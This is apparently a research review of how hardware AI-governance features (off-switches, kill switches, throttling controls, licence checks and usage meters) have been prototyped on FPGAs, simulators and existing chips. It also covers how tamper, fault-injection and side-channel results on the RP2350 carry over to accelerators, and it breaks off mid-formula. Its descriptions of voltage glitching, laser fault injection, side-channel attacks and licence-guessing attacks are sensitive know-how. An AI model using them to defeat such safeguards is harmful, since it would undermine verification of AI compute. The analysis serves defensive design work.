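FireSim, an open-source tool from the University of California, Berkeley, separates time on the simulated chip (the target) from time on the FPGA (the host). On an ordinary prototype, every FPGA cycle is a cycle of the target, but FireSim can stop the target's clock while the FPGA catches up.

FireSim passes messages called tokens between the simulated parts. Each token records the signals on a connection during one target cycle. A part can advance by a cycle only when it has a token on every input. If the memory data hasn't arrived, the processor is missing a token, so it waits, and no target time passes.

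FireSim's memory model, which Biancolin and colleagues call FASED, has two halves. One stores the data in the FPGA board's real memory. The other is a circuit that calculates when the simulated memory would respond, given which rows are open, which requests are waiting and when the chips need refreshing. Suppose the simulated memory should respond after 150 target cycles. If the board's memory delivers the data early, the model holds it until cycle 150. If the data is late, the model stops the target's clock until it arrives. Either way, the program on the simulated processor gets its data at cycle 150.

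The price is speed, which Biancolin and colleagues express as a ratio:

FMR = FPGA cycles / target cycles

At best, each target cycle takes one FPGA cycle. If the target expects memory to answer in one cycle and the board's memory takes *K* cycles, that target cycle takes *K* + 2 FPGA cycles. This correction slows the simulation only slightly when the simulated memory is slower than the board's, as it usually is, and the researchers ran their processors at more than 100 MHz. They also checked the memory model's commands against a reference model from the memory maker Micron to make sure they were legal.

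Canpolat and colleagues use a similar method, time scaling, but with real memory chips. To test it, they simulated a 100 MHz processor that used time scaling to behave as if it ran at 1 GHz, and compared it with a simulated 1 GHz processor. Across 28 programs, execution times differed by less than 0.1 percent on average.

Tokens also work between machines. *FireSim* (Karandikar, Mao and colleagues, 2018) used rented Amazon FPGAs to simulate 1,024 servers on a 200 gigabit-per-second network. The servers had 3.2 GHz processors, but the simulation ran at 3.4 MHz, so each simulated second took about 16 minutes. Renting the FPGAs, which were worth $12.8 million, cost about $100 an hour at spot prices. A group could use the same method to test whether a thousand guarantee processors add up their counts correctly when messages arrive late.

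FireSim can't predict the chip's clock speed, however. Karandikar and colleagues chose the 3.2 GHz in that experiment, which sets the length of a clock cycle in the memory and network models. If a usage meter added a slow path that held the real chip to 2.8 GHz, FireSim would still report results for 3.2 GHz, and they wouldn't show the slowdown.

The memory model has limits too. It covers DDR3, an older type of memory, one channel at a time, and does not cover the stacked memory on an accelerator. Biancolin and colleagues wrote it because they could not simply put a real memory controller, its electrical interface and the memory chips into the FPGA, so the prototype would never reveal a flaw in any of those parts.

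Even exact timing describes only the design being simulated. In one test, Karandikar and colleagues got only 1.4 gigabits per second through a 200-gigabit link with standard network software. They attributed this mainly to the simple processor they were simulating, and also to an immature version of Linux. The timing may have been accurate for that processor, but a faster one would have given a very different result. Similarly, a university that measures a governance feature on an open-source accelerator gets cycle counts for that accelerator, and has to argue separately that NVIDIA's accelerators would behave the same way.

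### What did ShEF prove about security on an FPGA?

A group can also build a security feature on an FPGA and rely on the FPGA's existing protections. The best precedent for governance hardware is *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2022), which lets a customer run an accelerator in an isolated execution environment on a public cloud's FPGA, where the cloud company cannot read or alter the data. *ShEF* assumes an adversary who has physical access to the FPGA, runs all the software on the attached computer and controls the cloud company's own logic on the FPGA. Verification faces a similar adversary, since the party under inspection owns the data centre.

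In ShEF, the FPGA maker burns a secret key into the chip and publishes the public half of a second key pair, whose private half is stored in encrypted firmware. At power-on, code fixed in the FPGA decrypts the firmware, which then computes a fingerprint of a small open-source program, the security kernel, and creates a signing key tied to that program and that chip. When a remote party sends a random number, the kernel returns it in a signed report with fingerprints of itself and the accelerator design. If the signatures trace back to the FPGA maker's published key and the fingerprints match, the remote party sends the key that unlocks the design.

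While the accelerator runs, a layer of logic called the Shield encrypts and authenticates all data sent to outside memory. It can also keep a counter inside the FPGA for each piece of data and increase it at every write, so that old data copied back into memory fails authentication. This would stop an owner from restoring an old usage count while the machine is on. But the FPGA's internal memory loses its contents at power-off, so a usage meter would still need permanent storage.

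Zhao and colleagues evaluated boot and attestation on different hardware from the Shield, because Amazon would not let them install their own boot process. They ran the complete boot and attestation sequence on an Ultra96, a small board in their own laboratory, with a Bitcoin-mining circuit as the accelerator. It took 5.1 seconds from power-on to a loaded design. They then measured the Shield's overhead on Amazon's FPGAs, assuming that boot and attestation had worked.

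The slowdown varied widely between accelerators. Bitcoin mining, which exchanges only a few bytes, hardly slowed down. A convolution from a neural network took 20 to 35 percent longer. DNNWeaver, a complete neural-network accelerator, took at least 3.2 times as long because it had to wait for the Shield to authenticate large blocks of weights. Replacing the authentication engine with several working in parallel reduced this to 2.31 times. In its largest configuration, the Shield used up to 11 percent of the FPGA's lookup tables.

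The authentication finding would probably hold on a custom chip, because it concerns the order in which the engines must work. The 2.31 figure would change, since it depends on how fast the FPGA's logic runs compared with its memory and on how many engines the designers included.

Zhao and colleagues measured boot time, area and slowdown, but did not attack the board. They based their security argument on the protocol and on protections that the FPGA maker had already built. They trust the manufacturer, the supply chain and the physical package, and they trust the fixed start-up code because critical systems already depend on it. They also rely on the FPGA's hidden key storage and tamper monitors. They installed the keys on the Ultra96 themselves, which the manufacturer would have to do for every chip in a real deployment.

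Two states that used ShEF for verification would therefore both have to trust AMD or Intel. If they designed their own guarantee processor instead, they would have to provide each of those protections themselves, and ShEF is not evidence that they could. Whether the results of physical attacks on an FPGA apply to other chips is a separate question, discussed later.

ShEF also leaves out an adversary who cuts the power, on the grounds that a cloud company would lose revenue by doing so. This omission matters for governance because a state that wanted to hide a training run might willingly switch off the device measuring it.

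### Which FPGA results carry over to an accelerator?

| Property | Does the result carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Yes, for the logic tested | Both chips come from the same RTL. Analogue circuits, the factory's own memory cells and the real accelerator's connections remain untested. |
| Cycle counts | Yes, if the group models memory and links at the right relative speed | An uncorrected prototype makes memory look too fast. FireSim corrects this for the memory it models, and only for the accelerator design it runs. |
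| Clock speed | No | The FPGA's wiring sets its speed, and FireSim takes the chip's clock as an input. |
| Area | Only to within a factor of two or so | The gap ranged from 17 to 54 times between circuits at 90 nm, and control logic grows more than matrix units do. |
| Power | No | Programmable wiring adds to dynamic power, and static power depends heavily on the manufacturing process. |
| Physical security | No, although the protocol's logic does | Key storage, start-up code, package and tamper monitors come from the FPGA maker. |

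## Which governance features have been prototyped so far, and on what?

FPGAs make it cheap to test a governance feature's logic, but most public work on these features has stopped at an earlier stage. One off-switch design exists only on paper. At Princeton University, one project produced a kill switch in RTL, and another used a simulator to test ways of slowing down a GPU. A 2023 demonstration ran on Intel processors, using security functions already in the chips.

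### An off-switch block on paper

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small, independent off-switch blocks on each accelerator. Each block stops working unless it has recently received permission, because an owner could keep a regulator's "off" signal from reaching the chip by shielding it and disconnecting it from the internet.

To get permission, a block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of governments. The authoriser signs it with a private key, and the signed nonce is the licence. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the factory wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block raises its usage allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and when it reaches zero the block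 stops.

Each block performs a small job the accelerator needs, such as sending a data packet left or right according to the first bit of its address. If some blocks stop, the whole computation goes wrong, so an attacker would have to bypass most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie wants the design to protect clusters of 10,000 chips or more against a covert project with a budget of around $1 billion.

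The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so an owner gains nothing by restoring an old value. However, every restart requires new licences. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, so that operators have time to fix a broken connection. But a data centre that lost both its power and its connection would stay down until someone delivered licences by another route, such as a satellite link.

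### Does the arithmetic hold?

The signature check accounts for nearly all of a block's size. Petrie estimates that it takes 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. They may take up more than 0.5 percent of the area, because memory cells are packed more densely than logic.

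The 9,000-gate figure is less reliable. It comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, which describes a 130 nm processor of 8,958 gates that uses a 163-bit key. The best general attack on such a key takes about 2<sup>81</sup> steps, compared with about 2<sup>128</sup> for the 256-bit keys in common use. A licence system meant to resist attack by a state would need the longer key and therefore a larger block. If the block doubled to 80,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 1 percent of the H100's transistors, which a chip maker might still accept.

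The processor is fast enough to check licences. The main step of the calculation takes 285,000 clock cycles, and checking a signature requires two such steps. Even at 100 kHz, the speed at which its designers measured its power use, the two steps take about six seconds, while a licence lasts hours or days.

Petrie also describes a block that avoids public-key cryptography, in case quantum computers become able to break it. This block would share a secret key with the authoriser and check licences with AES-256, a standard cipher. To show that it would be small, he cites an AES core of 20 µm² at 40 nm.

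That size is not plausible. A simple gate at 40 nm takes up a little under 1 µm², so 20 µm² would hold a couple of dozen gates. In 2011, Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues described an AES-128 core with 2,400 gates, the smallest reported at the time. Fitting its 9,600 or so transistors into 20 µm² would require a density of 480 million per mm². The H100, made on a process several generations newer than 40 nm, has at least 93 million per mm², since its die cannot exceed the largest printable field of 858 mm².

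The most likely explanation is an error in the units. Petrie's source for the figure is Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (2018). Its abstract gives only a relative size for the core, at least 55 percent smaller than the best earlier design with the same protection.

The mistake hardly affects Petrie's conclusion. *Domain-Oriented Masking* (2016) reports about 6,000 gates for an AES core with basic protection against side-channel attacks. That is about 24,000 transistors, fewer than the public-key block needs, and 10,000 such cores would use 0.3 percent of the H100's transistors. AES-256 would need somewhat more, because it stores a longer key.

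Petrie's estimate of the data traffic is too low. He expects each chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, but at 16 bytes per nonce that covers only 625 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would export 16 gigabytes of random-looking data for every round of licences, and its operator could reasonably worry that someone had hidden stolen data in it. Petrie recognises this concern for data centres with no outside connection.

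The nonces also have to be unpredictable. All blocks use the same public key, so a licence issued for one block would work on any other block that happened to produce the same nonce. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an old licence at about 10<sup>-25</sup>, assuming that authorisers have issued 36 trillion licences. That total corresponds to 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years. (His footnote says 1,000 blocks, which would give a tenth as many.)

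The estimate assumes that all 128 bits are random. They would come from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose timing varies with electrical noise. A manufacturing flaw or an attacker could make that timing more regular. If only 64 of the bits were unpredictable, about one new nonce in 500,000 would match an old licence. An attacker who had collected the licences could keep restarting the chip until a nonce matched one of them. To defend against this, Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness. A simulator cannot test this part of the design, and an FPGA would measure only the FPGA's own noise.

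His third type of block uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits. Each nonce specifies 50 of them, and a valid licence must contain those 50 bits. After five years of monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret. Petrie calculates that an attacker would then need about 2<sup>25</sup> guesses to forge a licence, which would take a year at one guess per second.

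This holds only if the block keeps requesting the same 50 bits. If it issues a new nonce after each wrong guess, the attacker has a 3/4 chance of getting each bit right, because they know half the bits and guess the others correctly half the time. The probability of getting all 50 right is (3/4)<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 1.8 million, so at one guess per second the attack takes about three weeks. Requiring more bits in each licence would restore the security margin but would need a larger secret.

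Petrie did not write RTL for any of these blocks or simulate them. His figures roughly support the claim that the blocks would take up little of the chip, but they leave out the effect on clock speed. The small job that each block controls would have to keep up with the accelerator. Petrie suggests placing the blocks where signals have time to spare, and acknowledges that thousands of them could complicate the layout. No one has checked that every route through a real accelerator would pass through a block.

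### A kill switch in RTL

In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, Forzani (2026) wrote working RTL code for a kill switch and added it to TinyGPU, a minimal open-source GPU made for teaching, and Vortex, a larger open-source design. The switch watches the path the GPU uses to write data from its caches to memory. When a valid 64-byte trigger message appears there, the switch disables or slows down the GPU's computation. Software running on the GPU has no interface for bypassing it.

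The circuit checks each message using a secret key stored on the chip and ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard cipher that also detects forged or altered messages. A counter lets it reject messages it has already accepted. Forzani confirmed that the circuit authenticated genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched the GPU between its states correctly. Each check took about 1,376 cycles, or just under a microsecond at 1.5 GHz.

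The thesis puts the circuit at less than one millionth of a GPU's die area. That comparison must be with a large commercial GPU, because any cipher would take up a noticeable share of TinyGPU. One millionth of the H100's 80 billion transistors is 80,000, or about 20,000 gates, which is plausible for this cipher. The thesis gives direct evidence about the logic but only an estimate of the area.

When no message arrives, Petrie's blocks stop the chip, but Forzani's switch lets it run, so an owner who could keep the trigger from reaching the chip would never lose any computing power. That may be acceptable in the situation Forzani designed for, where the adversary is software and the owner wants the switch to work, but in an agreement between states, the owner may want to keep the chip running.

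Forzani's chip also differs from Petrie's main block in storing a secret key, and an attacker who extracted it could forge messages to the chip. Petrie's block stores only a public key, so an attacker would gain nothing by reading it out. RTL tests cannot show how hard it would be to extract the secret key from a finished chip. The repeat counter has to keep its value when the power goes off. Otherwise the owner could record a message that turned the GPU back on, restart the machine and send the message again.

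### Throttling an A100 in simulation

Governments may sometimes want to slow an accelerator down without stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two other Princeton researchers tested ways to do this in Accel-Sim, a simulator that calculates how many cycles a GPU needs to run a program without simulating its individual gates. They configured it to model NVIDIA's A100, a 7 nm accelerator.

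They simulated matrix multiplications from two phases of running a language model. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, doing a lot of arithmetic on data that the GPU can reuse. In decode, it produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and spends much of its time waiting for memory. They chose four controls from a longer list of candidates. Three act on the L2 cache, the large on-chip memory that all the GPU's cores share. The fourth acts on the small memory inside each core, an idea from Malek's *The AI Kill Switch* (2026), another Princeton thesis.

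The table shows how much each control reduced performance at its strongest setting, which was one-eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay. A flip-flop is a one-bit register.

| Control | How it works | Prefill | Decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | Stops parts of the cache from taking new data | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 delay | Holds each request for extra cycles | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
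| L2 bandwidth | Limits how often the cache can reply | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Core memory access | Lets fewer parts of the memory work at once | 63% | 17% | None |

Because the controls affect prefill and decode differently, a regulator could slow one and leave the other almost unchanged. Ma and Forzani did not include training in these tests, but it consists largely of big matrix multiplications and so resembles prefill more than decode. An agreement to limit training would probably need to restrict the cache's size or bandwidth, since the extra delay would do little to slow it.

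They rejected some stronger controls. Slowing the clock of the network that connects the cores to the cache cut prefill performance by 87 percent, but also slowed every other program on the chip. Another way of shrinking the cache worked unevenly because some smaller settings hurt performance less than larger ones.

The core memory control took effect within about 5,000 cycles of being switched on, and the bandwidth limit within 5,000 to 7,000. The cache size control took about 80,000 cycles, because data already in the blocked parts stays usable until the program replaces it. At the A100's 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which is almost a thousand times too long.

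Ma and Forzani also applied the controls in pairs. If two controls each halve performance and act independently, together they should leave a quarter of it. To measure departures from this, they define a score:

CS = log(*P*<sub>ab</sub> × *P*<sub>base</sub> / (*P*<sub>a</sub> × *P*<sub>b</sub>))

Here *P*<sub>base</sub> is the normal performance, *P*<sub>a</sub> and *P*<sub>b</sub> are the performance under each control alone, and *P*<sub>ab</sub> is the performance under both. Independent controls score zero. With these definitions, a positive score means that the pair slows the GPU less than expected, which is the opposite of the paper's interpretation. For example, if a pair left 15 percent of normal performance when 25 percent was expected, the score would be log(0.15/0.25), which is negative. The paper's interpretation is correct if *P* stands for running time, which is probably what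 the researchers calculated.

Most pairs of controls slowed the GPU less than they would have if their effects were independent, because one control had already created the bottleneck that the other would have caused. Combining a smaller L2 cache with slower main memory was an exception. During prefill, the smaller cache sent more requests to main memory, so slowing that memory had a larger effect.

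Ma and Forzani calculate the flip-flop counts from formulas. For the L2 delay control, they multiply 267 bits of storage by the A100's 40 cache banks. All four controls together would add about 26,000 flip-flops, a trivial number on a chip with tens of billions of transistors, but the counts leave out the logic between the flip-flops. The core memory control needs no flip-flops, yet it adds a step to the path of every access to that memory. This step might lower the GPU's clock speed even with the control switched off, and neither Accel-Sim nor FireSim can show whether it does.

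The simulated programs split matrices into tiles sized for an ordinary GPU. An owner whose accelerators had been throttled for months would try other tile sizes and might recover part of the lost performance.

The researchers did not build the circuit that would decide when to throttle. A working system would need this circuit, which has only been described on paper. The researchers assume that nobody can alter the chip and that a trusted authority sends a trigger, which the chip checks cryptographically. They cite Petrie's blocks as a way to do this.

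### What can run on chips that already exist?

Mithril Security, a start-up, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, instead used hardware anyone could buy. In their scenario, the owner of a valuable AI model leases it to another party, which runs it on its own machines. The owner wants to keep the weights secret, track how much the borrower uses the model and be able to shut it down.

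Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a proof of concept that packages a model in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the machine's operator cannot read. The enclave uses the SGX security functions in Intel's server processors. It reports usage and includes an off-switch that the model's borrower should not be able to remove. The code is public and builds on BlindAI, open-source software that the security firm Quarkslab audited. The prototype runs slowly because it uses ordinary processors, and it would need protection against known hardware attacks before deployment.

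Those attacks are a serious problem for SGX. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several published ones, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt. The demonstration also controls only one model. A borrower who lost access to it could still train another on the same machine, so the off-switch protects the model's owner but would not enforce a limit on training.

Firmware licensing would control the whole chip through the low-level software that starts and runs it. Petrie (2025) cites his earlier design for an off-switch that relies on security hardware already in accelerators, and calls it the fastest way to get a hardware-backed off-switch. The H100 already has most of the necessary parts. Ansari notes that it checks its firmware's signature at startup, holds keys fused into the chip at manufacture and can prove its state to a remote party. New firmware could prevent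 the chip from running at full speed without a valid licence.

In a version that Ansari attributes to RAND, a US research organisation, a GPU with an expired licence drops to 1 percent of its normal performance, so 10,000 such GPUs would do the work of 100. Intel already sells something similar called Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra functions on a processor the customer has bought.

Universities cannot install their own licence check on an H100, whatever their budget, because the chip runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. NVIDIA could test firmware licensing on real accelerators much sooner than any university. Researchers can still use the functions that NVIDIA exposes, which may be why the Mithril demonstration relied on an enclave.

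Petrie considers firmware licensing vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks because the chip makes its decision in a few places. An attacker who disturbed the supply voltage at the right moment might get past a single check, but would have to succeed thousands of times against Petrie's blocks. Ansari quotes RAND's warning that the H100's security functions "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". NVIDIA designed those functions to keep cloud customers' data apart.

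The H100 also counts its floating-point operations and the data that crosses its links. A meter could use these counters, but engineers built them to find faults, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers using them the cheapest way to build a meter and the weakest against an adversary.

### Has anyone put a governance feature on an FPGA or a chip?

A search of arXiv papers posted since September 2025 and three web searches, including one for the engineering company Amodo Design, found no governance feature running on an FPGA or a custom chip. The searches did not cover news sites, so a recent or unpublished prototype may exist.

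The closest match is *WADJET* (2026), which presents and tests a scheme for authorising whole jobs on accelerators built from FPGAs with processors on the same chip. Authorising a job resembles checking a licence, but under an international agreement someone other than the machine's owner would have to issue the licence.

Guarantee processors may have got further in the past. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post from around early 2026, mentions a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024. The same month, such projects received about $4 million from the Future of Life Institute and another funder. The post doesn't describe what the prototype did or what hardware it used, and it reports no such projects were active when it was written. The blogger thinks progress stalled because hardware security is expensive and brings in little revenue.

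In a talk, davidad (David Dalrymple, a co-author of the guarantee processor proposal) split the question of feasibility into six smaller problems and said that not all of them had complete solutions. He also said the device must never become a tool for secretly watching its owner, whatever firmware updates arrive later. That requirement is hard to test on a prototype because it covers firmware that nobody has written yet.

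Nobody seems to have fabricated an off-switch block, even though the tiles for one would cost about €250. At eight transistors per standard cell, Petrie's block would need about 5,000 cells, or five Tiny Tapeout tiles at last year's price of €50 each. Once someone had written the RTL, a chip at 130 or 180 nm would show whether the licence check and the random number generator worked together, but not whether the block could resist an attacker at 3 nm.

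### How ready are these features?

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four categories based on technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use). The categories are "currently deployable" (levels 7 to 9), "near-term" (4 to 6), "requires R&D" (2 and 3) and "speculative" (1). Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious rating.

Eight of the 20 mechanisms have a version in Ansari's top group, including inspections, cloud billing records, electricity monitoring and export controls. None of the eight requires a new circuit in the accelerator. The table shows the ratings and the strongest public evidence for each mechanism discussed above.

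| Feature | Strongest public evidence | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch in the accelerator | Forzani's RTL for one switch; Petrie's paper design for thousands | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown | Ma and Forzani's simulation of an A100 | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Proof of what a chip is running | Mithril's demonstration on Intel processors | Requires R&D on accelerators |
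| Licence check using existing security functions | Functions on sale, licence check not shown | Near-term; requires R&D against states |
| Usage meter in the accelerator | Unprotected counters on the H100 | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | Second-hand report of a 2024 demonstration | Requires R&D |

Ansari's paper is dated 7 April 2026, six days before Forzani's thesis. It cites earlier work that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and it defines "requires R&D" partly by the absence of working prototypes. Forzani's switch is a working prototype of the logic, so the logic's rating could now rise to level 4, at which engineers have shown components working together in a laboratory. Ansari's rating for the security of an off-switch should stay the same, since nobody has attacked one.

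Ansari's wording for the top group is too broad. It includes mechanisms for which "functional prototypes or production systems exist", which would cover the Mithril demonstration, although its makers say it is not ready to deploy. Level 7 normally requires a prototype that works under real operating conditions, and Ansari's actual rating for this kind of mechanism follows that stricter standard.

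Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for one of Petrie's blocks once designers add protection against side channels and voltage attacks. The voltage concern is fair, because an attacker might use a voltage glitch to make a block accept a bad licence. The side-channel concern applies to the AES version and to Forzani's circuit, because both hold secret keys. It doesn't apply to Petrie's main block, which checks signatures with a public key and so has no secret to leak through its power draw.

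Remote slowdown gets a second, lower rating for political feasibility because many states would refuse to let a foreign authority disable their chips. The Princeton simulation cannot change that rating, although states might more readily accept a control that halves a chip's speed than one that turns it off.

Ansari lists usage meters among the features that treaty verification needs most, but newer work has made the least progress on them. Forzani's switch and the four throttling controls limit what a chip can do, but none of them counts operations and reports a signed total. Petrie's allowance comes closest because it falls with every operation, but his blocks do not report it. Researchers could add a meter to an open-source GPU such as Vortex. A small configuration fits on one FPGA, so a university could test the counting and the signed report without waiting for a chip maker.

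## Do tamper and side-channel results carry over from FPGAs and old nodes?

A usage meter on an FPGA has the same logic as a meter in a 3 nm accelerator, but an attacker who opens the FPGA finds AMD's or Intel's transistors, wiring and package. A chip from an old-node shuttle is closer to the accelerator because the university drew its layout, but its transistors are larger and fewer layers of metal cover them. O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of a 2024 workshop with hardware-security researchers, list protection against physical tampering, including by states, among the open problems. Researchers can still learn a good deal about tampering from cheap chips, and the best public example is a microcontroller that sells for about a dollar.

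### What happened when Raspberry Pi paid people to attack its chip?

Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a chip that TSMC makes at 40 nm, in August 2024. The chip can reject firmware that lacks a valid signature, and it stores keys in memory whose bits can each be written only once. Its owner can permanently disable the debugging connection, and detectors halt the chip when the supply voltage is abnormal. A governance device would need many of these protections.

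According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company first offered $10,000 to anyone who extracted a secret from the write-once memory within a month. When nobody did, it doubled the prize, extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and received four valid entries, all of which needed physical access to the chip. Hextree, a security firm Raspberry Pi had hired, found another weakness.

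| Finder | What failed | Fixed in the 2025 revision? | Specific to this 40 nm chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | A power fault made the chip misread its security settings at start-up | Yes | Partly, because it depends on how this memory behaves when power drops |
| Marius Muench | A voltage glitch led the chip to run unsigned code | Yes | The firmware error is not, but the ease of glitching is |
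| Kévin Courdesses | A laser pulse led the chip to check the signature of the wrong data | Yes | The same |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses stopped the chip from locking its key memory | Yes | The same |
| IOActive | An ion-beam microscope revealed stored bits | No | Tested only at 40 nm |

If the contest had closed after its first month, Raspberry Pi could have announced that nobody had broken the chip. After the contest, it lowered its estimates of how well the glitch detectors work, how hard it is to cause several faults in one attack, and how much a laser attack costs.

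The corrected chip came out in July 2025. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that engineers changed only some of the wiring layers, which also hold the start-up program. In September 2026 the Ledger Donjon laboratory extracted a locked secret from this version too, with debugging permanently disabled and the glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) explains that the researchers used a laser to change a register that lets trusted software override the debugging lock. They needed physical access, destructive preparation and about $250,000 of equipment, which is 0.025 percent of the $1 billion budget that Petrie assumes for a covert project.

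### Faults: the consequence carries over, the difficulty does not

Muench's attack worked because of a gap in the firmware. The code that received the command had protection against faults, but the function it called did not check its inputs, so skipping a single instruction was enough for the attack to succeed. The same firmware would have this gap on a 3 nm chip.

A university can look for such gaps on an FPGA by deliberately flipping bits in the design and observing the effects. If a licence checker has 5,000 registers and its start-up takes 100,000 cycles, there are 500 million ways to flip one bit in one cycle. An FPGA at 50 MHz replays the start-up in 2 milliseconds, so it could try them all in 12 days. A simulator running 10,000 cycles per second would need about 158 years. Hextree's attack needed two faults, but there are about 10<sup>17</sup> possible pairs, too many to try on either,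 so designers have to choose which pairs to test.

Cullen's finding would have been harder to catch on an FPGA. The chip checks for power faults by reading a known value next to each important setting. When the memory's power dropped, it could keep returning the last value it had read. If the chip then took the known value as a setting, that value happened to turn debugging on. An FPGA's own memory doesn't behave like this, so the test would have exposed the flaw only if someone had already known about the behaviour and modelled it.

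How easily an attacker can cause a fault depends on the finished chip. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) explain in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review of attacks on AI accelerators, that a dip in the supply voltage slows signals until some arrive too late. On an FPGA prototype with a 20-nanosecond cycle, a signal might need 8 nanoseconds. If a dip slows it by 15 percent, it still arrives in time, after 9.2 nanoseconds. A 2,400 MHz accelerator has a cycle of only 0.42 nanoseconds. With the same slowdown, a signal that needs 0.38 nanoseconds would take 0.44 and cause an error. The FPGA prototype would therefore seem to resist glitches that could cause errors in the real chip. However, a large accelerator has far more capacitance on its power supply, which smooths out short dips.

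Laser attacks are less precise on smaller nodes. Infrared light that passes through silicon has a wavelength of about 1 µm, and the laser spot can't be much smaller than that. A spot 1 µm across covers roughly one simple gate at 40 nm. On NVIDIA's H100, which averages at least 93 million transistors per mm², the same spot would cover 70 transistors or more, so an attacker couldn't target a single bit. But designers often protect a setting by storing several copies and taking a vote, as on the RP2350, and one pulse could upset copies that sit side by side. An accelerator's designers would have to place the copies further apart than the width of the spot, and neither an FPGA nor an old-node layout would show whether they had done so.

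The contest is also relevant to two of the defences Petrie proposes for his off-switch blocks: glitch detectors and randomised timing. The RP2350's detectors missed enough glitches to make attacks feasible, and Hextree found that attackers could measure its random delays through a side channel. Petrie's main defence is the number of blocks, which the contest did not test.

### Side channels

In a power side-channel attack, the attacker guesses a few bits of the key, predicts how much power the chip would draw if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with many measurements. A textbook estimate of the number of measurements needed is

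*N* ≈ 28/*ρ*<sup>2</sup>

where *ρ* is the correlation between the prediction for the correct guess and the measured power. A correlation of 0.1 requires about 2,800 measurements, and a correlation of 0.01 requires 280,000.

Power side-channel attacks are usually easier on an FPGA than on a chip built from standard cells. Kuon and Rose found that a circuit built from lookup tables used 14 times as much dynamic power as the same circuit in standard cells. If most of the noise comes from the attacker's instruments, a signal 14 times stronger means the attacker needs only about 1/200 as many measurements. If the noise comes from other circuits on the same FPGA, it grows with the signal, and the attacker's advantage shrinks. A smaller node helps the defender because each gate moves less charge when it switches.

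This reasoning covers unprotected circuits. The usual protection, masking, splits each secret value into random shares that the circuit processes separately. It fails if two shares are briefly combined, for instance inside a gate whose inputs arrive at different times. Arrival times on an FPGA depend on its lookup tables and programmable wiring, so they differ in a custom layout. A masked circuit that passes leakage tests on an FPGA may therefore leak on a custom chip, or the reverse. Some errors, such as using the same random number twice, carry over because they are in the RTL.

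Lee and colleagues point out that accelerators are difficult targets for side-channel attacks. Hundreds of arithmetic units work at once, so an attacker measures a mixture of their signals, and the model's weights are far larger than a 128- or 256-bit key. These obstacles protect a governance feature less, because its signing key is short and the accelerator's owner decides what else the chip is doing. An owner could leave the arithmetic units idle and measure the signing circuit alone, unless the designers made the chip generate noise while it signs.

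The owner may not need a laboratory to attack the chip. Lee and colleagues describe attacks on accelerators through a software interface for monitoring power. In other attacks, one user of a shared FPGA built a circuit that picked up the activity of another user's accelerator. These attacks were measured on real FPGAs, and they matter for any design that puts a guarantee processor on the same chip as logic the owner controls.

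Raspberry Pi is running a second contest on its 40 nm RP2350 chip, with a $20,000 prize for anyone who recovers a key from its protected version of AES. The software splits secrets into shares, a technique called masking, and randomises the order of its operations. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reported no winner after almost six months. The company then switched off the randomisation to make the attack easier, and later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026. Its own engineers could tell a key of all zeros from a key of all ones, but could not use this to narrow down a real key. These results are encouraging for software masking on a small processor. But the first contest also had no winner at first, and the prize covers little of a specialist's time.

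### Random number generators

Petrie's licence scheme gets its random numbers from ring oscillators, in which electrical noise slightly varies the length of each cycle. If one cycle varies by *σ*, the total drift after *n* cycles is about *σ*√*n*. Suppose a ring has a period of 1 nanosecond and varies by 3 picoseconds per cycle. After about 28,000 cycles, or 28 microseconds, the drift reaches half a period, and sampling the ring then gives an almost perfectly unpredictable bit. At one bit per sample, generating a 128-bit nonce takes 3.6 milliseconds.

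A standard model gives the unpredictability of each sampled bit as roughly

*H* ≈ 1 − 0.58 e<sup>−4π²*q*²</sup>

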